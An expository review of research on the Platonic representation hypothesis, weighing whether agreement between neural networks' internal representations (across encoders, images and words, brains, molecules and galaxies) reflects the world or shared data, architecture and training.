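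Jha and colleagues also report clear examples of failed searches. With unrelated encoders, only 3 of 15 training runs reached 80 per cent accuracy in the time allowed, so someone who tried once would probably have concluded that the two encoders had nothing in common. Translation from GTE to GTR reached 91 per cent accuracy, but this fell to about 0 when they removed any one of the conditions from training. Accuracy was 1 per cent with 10,000 GTE vectors instead of a million, and 81 per cent with 50,000. The encoders stayed the same in each case, so none of these failures reflects a difference in structure.

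### Pictures and words

Jha and colleagues limit their claim to networks with the same objective and the same kind of data. The Platonic representation hypothesis also covers networks with different objectives and different kinds of data, so matching pictures to words without paired examples would test it much more directly. Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025) attempted this in *It's a (Blind) Match!* with more than 30 image models and 27 language models.

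For each class, such as "frog", they averaged an image model's vectors over many photographs and a language model's vectors over several phrases. They then made a table of the distances between classes for each model, and searched for the order of classes that made the two tables match best. With ten classes, a computer can find an order that is guaranteed to be the best.

Most pairs of models did better than the 10 per cent expected from guessing. The image-only model DINOv2 gave the best results, reaching 80 per cent with one language model on CIFAR-10 and 100 per cent with another on CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes but different photographs.

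Ten per cent is a lenient baseline because four of the ten classes are vehicles and six are animals. A matching that separated vehicles from animals but was otherwise random would score 20 per cent on average. Scores of 80 and 100 per cent are far higher than that, so the models' representations must also share some relations among the animals and among the vehicles.

It is less clear that the models agree on distances in particular. When Schnaus and colleagues searched for the order with the greatest overlap of nearest neighbours, DINOv2 and one language model scored 59 per cent on CIFAR-10, compared with 69.5 per cent when the search used distances instead. The gap may be due to chance, because the distance scores had a standard deviation of 24 points across random samples of photographs.

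With more classes, the results depend on the choice of classes. Schnaus and colleagues picked the subsets of CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100 on which the two models agreed best, and matched them accurately in many problems with fewer than 40 classes. But finding those subsets required the correct pairing, so the results show only that some favourable sets of classes exist. Accuracy fell as they added classes. Beyond about 40, they could no longer confirm that they had found the best matching, so a poor result might be due to the search or to the models.

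On the ten-class problems, where the best order is known, the search method can make a large difference. On CIFAR-10, with the same two models, two standard methods stopped at suboptimal orders and got 34 and 38 per cent of the classes right on average, while methods that always found the best order got 100 per cent.

Schnaus and colleagues also tried classifying pictures without any labels. They used a clustering algorithm to sort the CIFAR-10 photographs into ten groups, then matched the groups to the ten class names by distance. This labelled between 27 and 51 per cent of the photographs correctly, depending on the models. The test is stricter than the first because the real classes no longer define the groups.

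Colours allow a similar comparison between language models and people. *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences* (2023) collected judgements of how similar 93 colours are, from people with typical and atypical colour vision and from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It compared these sets of judgements using a form of optimal transport that relies only on the distances within each set and can match a colour partly to each of several others. The paper reports correspondences between people's judgements and the language models'.

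It also compared people's colour judgements with two standard systems of colour coordinates, RGB and LAB. Distances between colours in these systems correlated fairly well with the judgements of people with typical colour vision, yet the blind match failed. Agreement on the broad layout is enough for a high correlation, but a correct match also requires distinguishing each colour from its neighbours. Symmetry may have contributed too, because hues lie roughly around a circle, and a match that rotates the whole circle by a few places could fit almost as well as the right one.

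## Finding out whether shared structure comes from the world, the data or the training

Matching pictures to words without known pairs shows that two models share some structure, but not where they got it. Huh and colleagues argue that it comes from the world, much as we believe two witnesses who separately describe the same accident. We would trust the witnesses less if they had read the same newspaper report. Bayes' rule makes this exact:

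odds after seeing agreement = odds before × P(agreement if the world caused it) / P(agreement if something else did).

If models would agree just as much for some other reason, their agreement is no evidence that they have captured reality. Four other causes are plausible:

| Possible cause | How it could make models agree | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Overlapping data | Web text and web photographs both record what people find interesting | Train on data with no common source |
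| Architecture | Networks of similar design may group inputs alike whatever they learn | Compare untrained networks, and vary the design |
| Objective and training method | Developers mostly use the same few losses and settings | Change one of them and keep the data |
| Researchers' aims | Developers keep the designs that do well on the same human-centred tests | Compare with systems that nobody built for those tests |

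Huh and colleagues concede that AI researchers often try to imitate human reasoning, which could produce human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. They also mention the "hardware lottery", the idea that a design may succeed because it suits the available chips. They limit their argument to systems that do many tasks well, since a system with one narrow purpose may do better with shortcuts that have little to do with reality.

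### Why agreement doesn't settle what a state represents

The inference also has a philosophical gap. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) uses an argument that the philosopher Jerry Fodor made in 1987. Suppose a brain state occurs whenever someone sees a dog, whenever a certain pattern of light reaches the eye, and sometimes when a horse walks past in the dark. We can't tell from the correlations alone whether the state represents dogs, the pattern of light, or "dog or horse in the dark". If it represents the last, the person who took the horse for a dog made no mistake. Fodor called this the disjunction problem.

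Comparing kernels doesn't show what two networks represent, because they may have the same similarities between inputs whether both track dogs or both track fur texture. Landau and Keren recommend studying what a state does, by identifying the parts of a network that carry the information, finding out which later parts use it, and showing how it helps the network succeed at a task. This is close to Shea's condition that a system must exploit a structural match. The approach also avoids tying content to biological evolution, which language models lack, because on Shea's view learning can give a state its function too.

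A defender of the Platonic hypothesis can reply that it claims only that models converge on a shared statistical model of whatever generates their data, a weaker reading that Landau and Keren themselves describe. Huh and colleagues suggest something similar in a footnote, which treats the joint distribution of observations as the Platonic reality. This reply works, but it makes the hypothesis much weaker. Huh and colleagues also compare their hypothesis to convergent realism, the view that science is converging on the truth, and a match in statistics doesn't establish convergence on the truth.

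Gröger and colleagues found that larger models can get higher agreement scores by chance, which Landau and Keren see as a practical case of the disjunction problem. The two problems seem separate, because even if models agreed perfectly after correcting for chance, we still wouldn't know whether they track dogs or fur.

### How alike networks are before training

Untrained networks can't have learned anything about the world, so their agreement must have another source. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared 14 language models on 800 problems. Pairs of trained models had an average CKA of 0.61, while pairs of untrained versions averaged 0.86. Neighbour overlap was also higher without training, at 0.59 compared with 0.44. The paper concludes that much of the agreement comes from architecture.

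Untrained networks can resemble each other, but training could erase that likeness and create a new one. *To Align or Not To Align* (2026) found evidence of this in vision networks. Two untrained networks of the same architecture shared 83 per cent of their neighbours on average, and untrained networks from different families shared 54 per cent. A trained network and an untrained one shared only 19 per cent. Language models showed the same pattern. Trained networks therefore don't agree merely because they have kept the geometry they started with. But even untrained networks can score highly when they receive the same inputs, so researchers should report the untrained score beside the trained one.

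Architecture may still affect what networks learn. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026), architectural family predicted the alignment between four language models better than developer or data source did. This is weak evidence, because four models make only six pairs. In the same paper, concepts with related topics clustered robustly in three of the four models, but true synonyms with different wording did so in only one. One would expect models that share the statistics of text to group topics that come up together, but a model of the world should give similar vectors to two names for the same thing.

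Other researchers have varied one design choice at a time. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) examined 25 networks that shared an architecture and training images but learned different visual tasks, and seven CLIP models that differed only in their training data. It measured how far the dimensions of each model's representation recur in other models, and no single design choice accounted for how far they recur. This makes it unlikely that one objective or one dataset produces all the agreement. Overlap between datasets remains a possible cause, since all seven CLIP models learned from captioned pictures on the web.

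The amount of data raises the same difficulty. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) tried to predict the alignment of 435 pairs of models from their properties. Pairs aligned better when both models had been trained on a lot of text and images. The paper attributes this to larger datasets making representations less noisy, but two very large web datasets are also more likely to overlap.

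### Changing the training while the data stay the same

Shi and colleagues proved that the training method alone can determine whether two networks have the same distances between their representations of inputs. They studied a linear autoencoder, which multiplies its input by a matrix E to get a representation, then multiplies that representation by a matrix W to recover the input.

For example, suppose each input has two numbers, and the network handles them separately. It multiplies each number by a weight e to form the representation, then by a weight w to form the output, so it recovers the number perfectly if ew = 1. Training in very small steps never changes e² − w². If that difference starts at 0, training ends with e = w = 1. If it starts at 1.5, training ends with e² = 2 and w² = 0.5, and the representation scales that number by 1.41.

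Now take three inputs, P = (0, 0), Q = (1.2, 0) and R = (0, 1), and two runs with different random starting points:

| | Distance from P to Q | Distance from P to R | P's nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 stretches the second number | 1.20 | 1.41 | Q |
| Run 2 stretches the first number | 1.70 | 1.00 | R |

Both runs recover every input perfectly, so more data can't make their distances match. Weight decay penalises e² + w², which for a given product ew is smallest when e = w, so adding it makes every run end with the same distances.

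In experiments with such autoencoders, none of 48 pairs of runs without weight decay met the researchers' thresholds for agreement on neighbours, distances or CKA, whatever the amount of data. With weight decay, pairs agreed reliably when trained on 4,096 or more examples. Models might agree on distances partly because their developers all use weight decay. The effect of weight decay depends on what else differs between the networks. Ziyin and Chuang prove that it destroys perfect alignment in their setting, where the networks receive differently transformed inputs.

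The objective matters in another way. Shi and colleagues compared two contrastive losses, InfoNCE and the spectral contrastive loss, in a small artificial world. With unlimited data, if D is the squared distance between two items under InfoNCE, the spectral loss gives

2(1 − e^(−D/2t)),

where t is a setting called the temperature. At t = 0.5, squared distances of 1 and 2 become 1.26 and 1.73. The order is the same, but the second is no longer twice the first. Two models can therefore learn the same relation and still disagree on distances. In simulations with eight items, no pair of learners agreed on the whole order after about 270 million examples, but 94 of 96 pairs did after 17 billion.

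Trained image networks fit these theorems only partly. In networks trained on 250,000 synthetic pictures, all 96 pairs with weight decay agreed on both distances and neighbours in the layer tested. But all 96 pairs without it also agreed on neighbours, which Shi and colleagues had predicted they wouldn't do reliably. With the two contrastive losses, all 64 pairs of image networks disagreed even on neighbours after 500,000 pictures. Allowing any increasing curve between their distances, rather than only a straight line, reduced the mismatch by only about 15 per cent. The theorems show that good performance and enough data don't always fix the distances, but they don't explain why real networks agree or disagree.

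In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) found an extreme case of networks with the same output but different internal representations. Each network takes the coordinates of a pixel and returns its colour, so it draws a single picture. Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing which ones to develop further. The researchers then used stochastic gradient descent to train other networks to draw the same pictures, including one of a skull. Drawing each neuron's activity as a picture shows how a network builds up its output.

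The bred networks tended to build the picture from whole, reusable parts. In the other networks, information about one feature was split into disconnected pieces that interfered with other features. Changing weights in the bred networks also varied meaningful features of the picture much better than it did in the others.

This shows that networks can behave identically without having the same internal organisation. It also suggests that the models in convergence studies might resemble one another because almost all of them learned by some form of gradient descent. But the experiment has limits. Each network learned only one picture, so the experiment did not test the effect of learning many tasks. Neurons can also look very different even when the distances between the representations of inputs are unchanged, as happens when a representation is rotated.

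*Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) measured similarity between inputs with CKA and reached a compatible result. Small networks with different training histories still had different representations after 50,000 updates, even though they recognised handwritten digits equally well.

### One environment seen through different encoders

Robotics was one of the fields where Huh and colleagues did not yet see convergence. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested for convergence in five simulated control tasks, such as steering through a maze and moving a rope. A frozen vision encoder turned each video frame into vectors, and a six-layer transformer learned to predict the next frame's vectors from the recent frames and actions. The encoders were three vision transformers (DINOv2, SigLIP and MAE) and a convolutional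 network (ResNet). All the predictors had the same design and objective.

Li and colleagues measured how many neighbours the other predictors shared with the one that worked with the smallest DINOv2. The overlap rose during ten passes through the data in most tasks for SigLIP and MAE, but it stayed low for the ResNet.

The encoders already resembled one another to some extent, so the predictors might have inherited their similarity. Li and colleagues checked this by measuring overlap among the encoders, then among the predictors after one pass and after ten. The predictors usually overlapped less than the encoders after one pass, but their overlap often rose again by the tenth. Meanwhile, the predictors generally did not become more like their own encoders. This is good evidence that learning to predict the same environment created some of the agreement.

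It's less clear why the ResNet's representations stayed far from the reference. In the maze, planning with the ResNet succeeded 76 per cent of the time, slightly more often than with the three larger versions of DINOv2, which were much closer to the reference. Architecture is therefore a more likely explanation there than lack of ability, although the ResNet led to poor planning in several other tasks and the study included only one ResNet.

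The researchers also used small neural networks to stitch the first three layers of one predictor to the last three of another. The table gives the share of attempts in which the combined predictor reached its goal.

| First three layers | Last three layers | Maze | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | SigLIP | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| SigLIP | DINOv2 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| DINOv2 | MAE | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| SigLIP | MAE | 0.88 | 0.50 |
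| MAE | DINOv2 | 0.74 | 0.02 |
| MAE | SigLIP | 0.72 | 0.00 |

In the maze, the predictors are mostly interchangeable. In the Wall task, where the agent has to get past a wall, the early layers of the MAE predictor are almost useless when joined to the other predictors. Li and colleagues attribute this to MAE's weaker planning, but the intact MAE predictor succeeded in 56 per cent of attempts, so weaker planning alone can't explain a success rate of zero. They did not try joining the ResNet's predictor to the others because the ResNet's features have an incompatible format.

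This study shows that inherited similarity isn't the whole explanation. All the predictors had the same objective, design and data, so any of these could still explain the shared structure.

### Changing the images and comparing with the brain

The human brain is a useful comparison because no AI researcher designed it. Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, trained eight versions of the image model DINOv3 from scratch, varying model size, training length and image type. They then fitted a linear map from each model's activations to brain scans of people looking at the same pictures. They scored each model by the correlation between predicted and measured activity on new pictures, averaged over the brain.

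| What varied | Score |
|---|---|
| Training of the largest model | 0.03 before, 0.09 after |
| Size, from 21 million to 1.1 billion parameters | 0.096 to 0.107 |

Training affected the similarity much more than size did, so the architecture alone doesn't produce most of it. The average correlation is low partly because it includes many brain areas that have little to do with vision. The correlation at the best-matched location was 0.45.

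To test the effect of the data, Raugel and colleagues trained three models of the same size on 10 million images each, one on everyday photographs, one on satellite images and one on microscope images of cells. All three became more like the brain as they trained. People don't grow up looking at cells through a microscope, so a model and the brain can become somewhat alike without having seen the same things. Raugel and colleagues suggest that simple statistics common to many kinds of images are enough to make a model resemble early visual areas. The model trained on everyday photographs was still the most similar to the brain, even in those areas, so similar experience matters too.

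These results are evidence that neither overlapping data nor architecture fully explains the shared structure. All eight models came from the same family and had the same training objective, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of either. A linear fit also tests only for shared information, not isometry.

### Molecules, materials and galaxies

In physics and chemistry, researchers can check models against an independent account of the domain. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models. Some took molecules as input in the form of strings of letters, others took the positions of atoms in space, and others handled proteins. Many were interatomic potentials, which are networks trained to predict the energy of an arrangement of atoms and the force on each atom.

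String-based models and position-based models agreed more closely than any image and language models did in the study by Huh and colleagues. That makes sense, because the string nearly determines the shape of the small molecules in this test. Models of protein sequences and models of protein structures agreed almost twice as closely as the string-based and position-based models did.

The researchers also found that models that predicted the energies of materials more accurately were more like UMA Medium, the most accurate one. Overlapping data could explain part of this. UMA Medium was trained partly on OMat24, which also supplied the test materials, so we would expect other models trained on OMat24 both to predict well and to resemble it. However, the trend also appeared within families, including among models that differed only in size. Shi and colleagues note that nobody has corrected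 these scores for chance.

MACE-OFF is an exception that fits the data explanation well. It learned from a separate collection of molecules and predicted the energies of small molecules accurately, but its representation was unlike those of the other good models. Edamadaka and colleagues think it settled on a solution that doesn't transfer, and results on a broader benchmark support this. Still, MACE-OFF shows that a model can be accurate on a set of molecules without sharing the common representation of them.

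A more direct test compared models by architecture and training data. On familiar materials, networks with different architectures trained on the same data had more similar representations than networks with the same architecture trained on different data. On large molecules unlike anything in most models' training, the representations grouped by architecture instead.

On those unfamiliar molecules, nearly all the models predicted energies poorly, yet their representations contained much the same information. By global measures, the representations were more alike than they were on familiar materials. This is the clearest evidence that agreement doesn't imply accuracy. A researcher who measured only agreement would have mistaken this shared failure for convergence on reality, but comparing the predictions with the known energies revealed it.

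The energies are an imperfect standard because they come from density functional theory, an approximate way of solving the equations of quantum mechanics, so models trained on them may also share its errors. Measured properties would be a more independent standard.

Li and Walsh (2025), in *Platonic representation of foundation machine learning interatomic potentials*, described atoms by their similarity to a set of anchor atoms and found a consistent geometry across seven potentials. The seven learned from overlapping sets of materials, so this doesn't rule out shared data as the cause either. Edamadaka and colleagues found that certain Orb models agree strongly with MACE, whereas Li and Walsh found almost no overlap between the neighbours of single atoms in Orb and MACE. Shi and colleagues note that the two studies used different measures and materials, and that Edamadaka and colleagues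 averaged over whole structures while Li and Walsh looked at single atoms. Nobody has yet run both tests on the same materials.

Astronomy has the further advantage that instruments can record one galaxy in several ways without anyone describing it in words. In *The Platonic Universe*, Duraphe, Smith and colleagues compared models on telescope images and spectra and found that agreement between the models generally rose with their capacity, which human captions can't have caused. In a later version of the study, Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues propose comparing the representations with the physical parameters that astronomers already use, which would test them against the galaxies themselves.

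### A more telling experiment

The most informative test would combine three conditions that these studies meet only separately: data with no common source, different architectures and training methods, and a domain whose structure the researchers already know. Doshi and colleagues came close by training networks on two invented languages that shared part of a grammar but no words, but the networks had the same architecture and training objective.

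A simulated world of colliding balls would make all three possible. A convolutional network could learn from silent videos of half the scenes, and a transformer from sound recordings of the other half, with different objectives and weight decay settings. Before training, the researchers would write down the relation they expect the networks to preserve, such as differences in the balls' mass and speed, and rival relations, such as how similar two frames look. After training, they would test both networks on new scenes recorded as both video and sound, and compare them with untrained copies.

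| Do the networks agree with each other? | Does each match the known structure? | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Both learned the structure of the simulated world |
| Yes | No | They share a bias, or both track some simpler feature |
| No | Yes | They share the chosen relation but differ in the rest of their vectors |
| No | No | They have not converged |

Even in the first case, the networks might match the known structure by accident. The researchers could check by changing one law of the simulation, for instance so that heavy balls bounce like light ones, and training new networks in the same way. If the agreement comes from the world, both representations should change to fit the new law. If the representations agree just as well but still fit the old law, the agreement comes from the networks' design or training.
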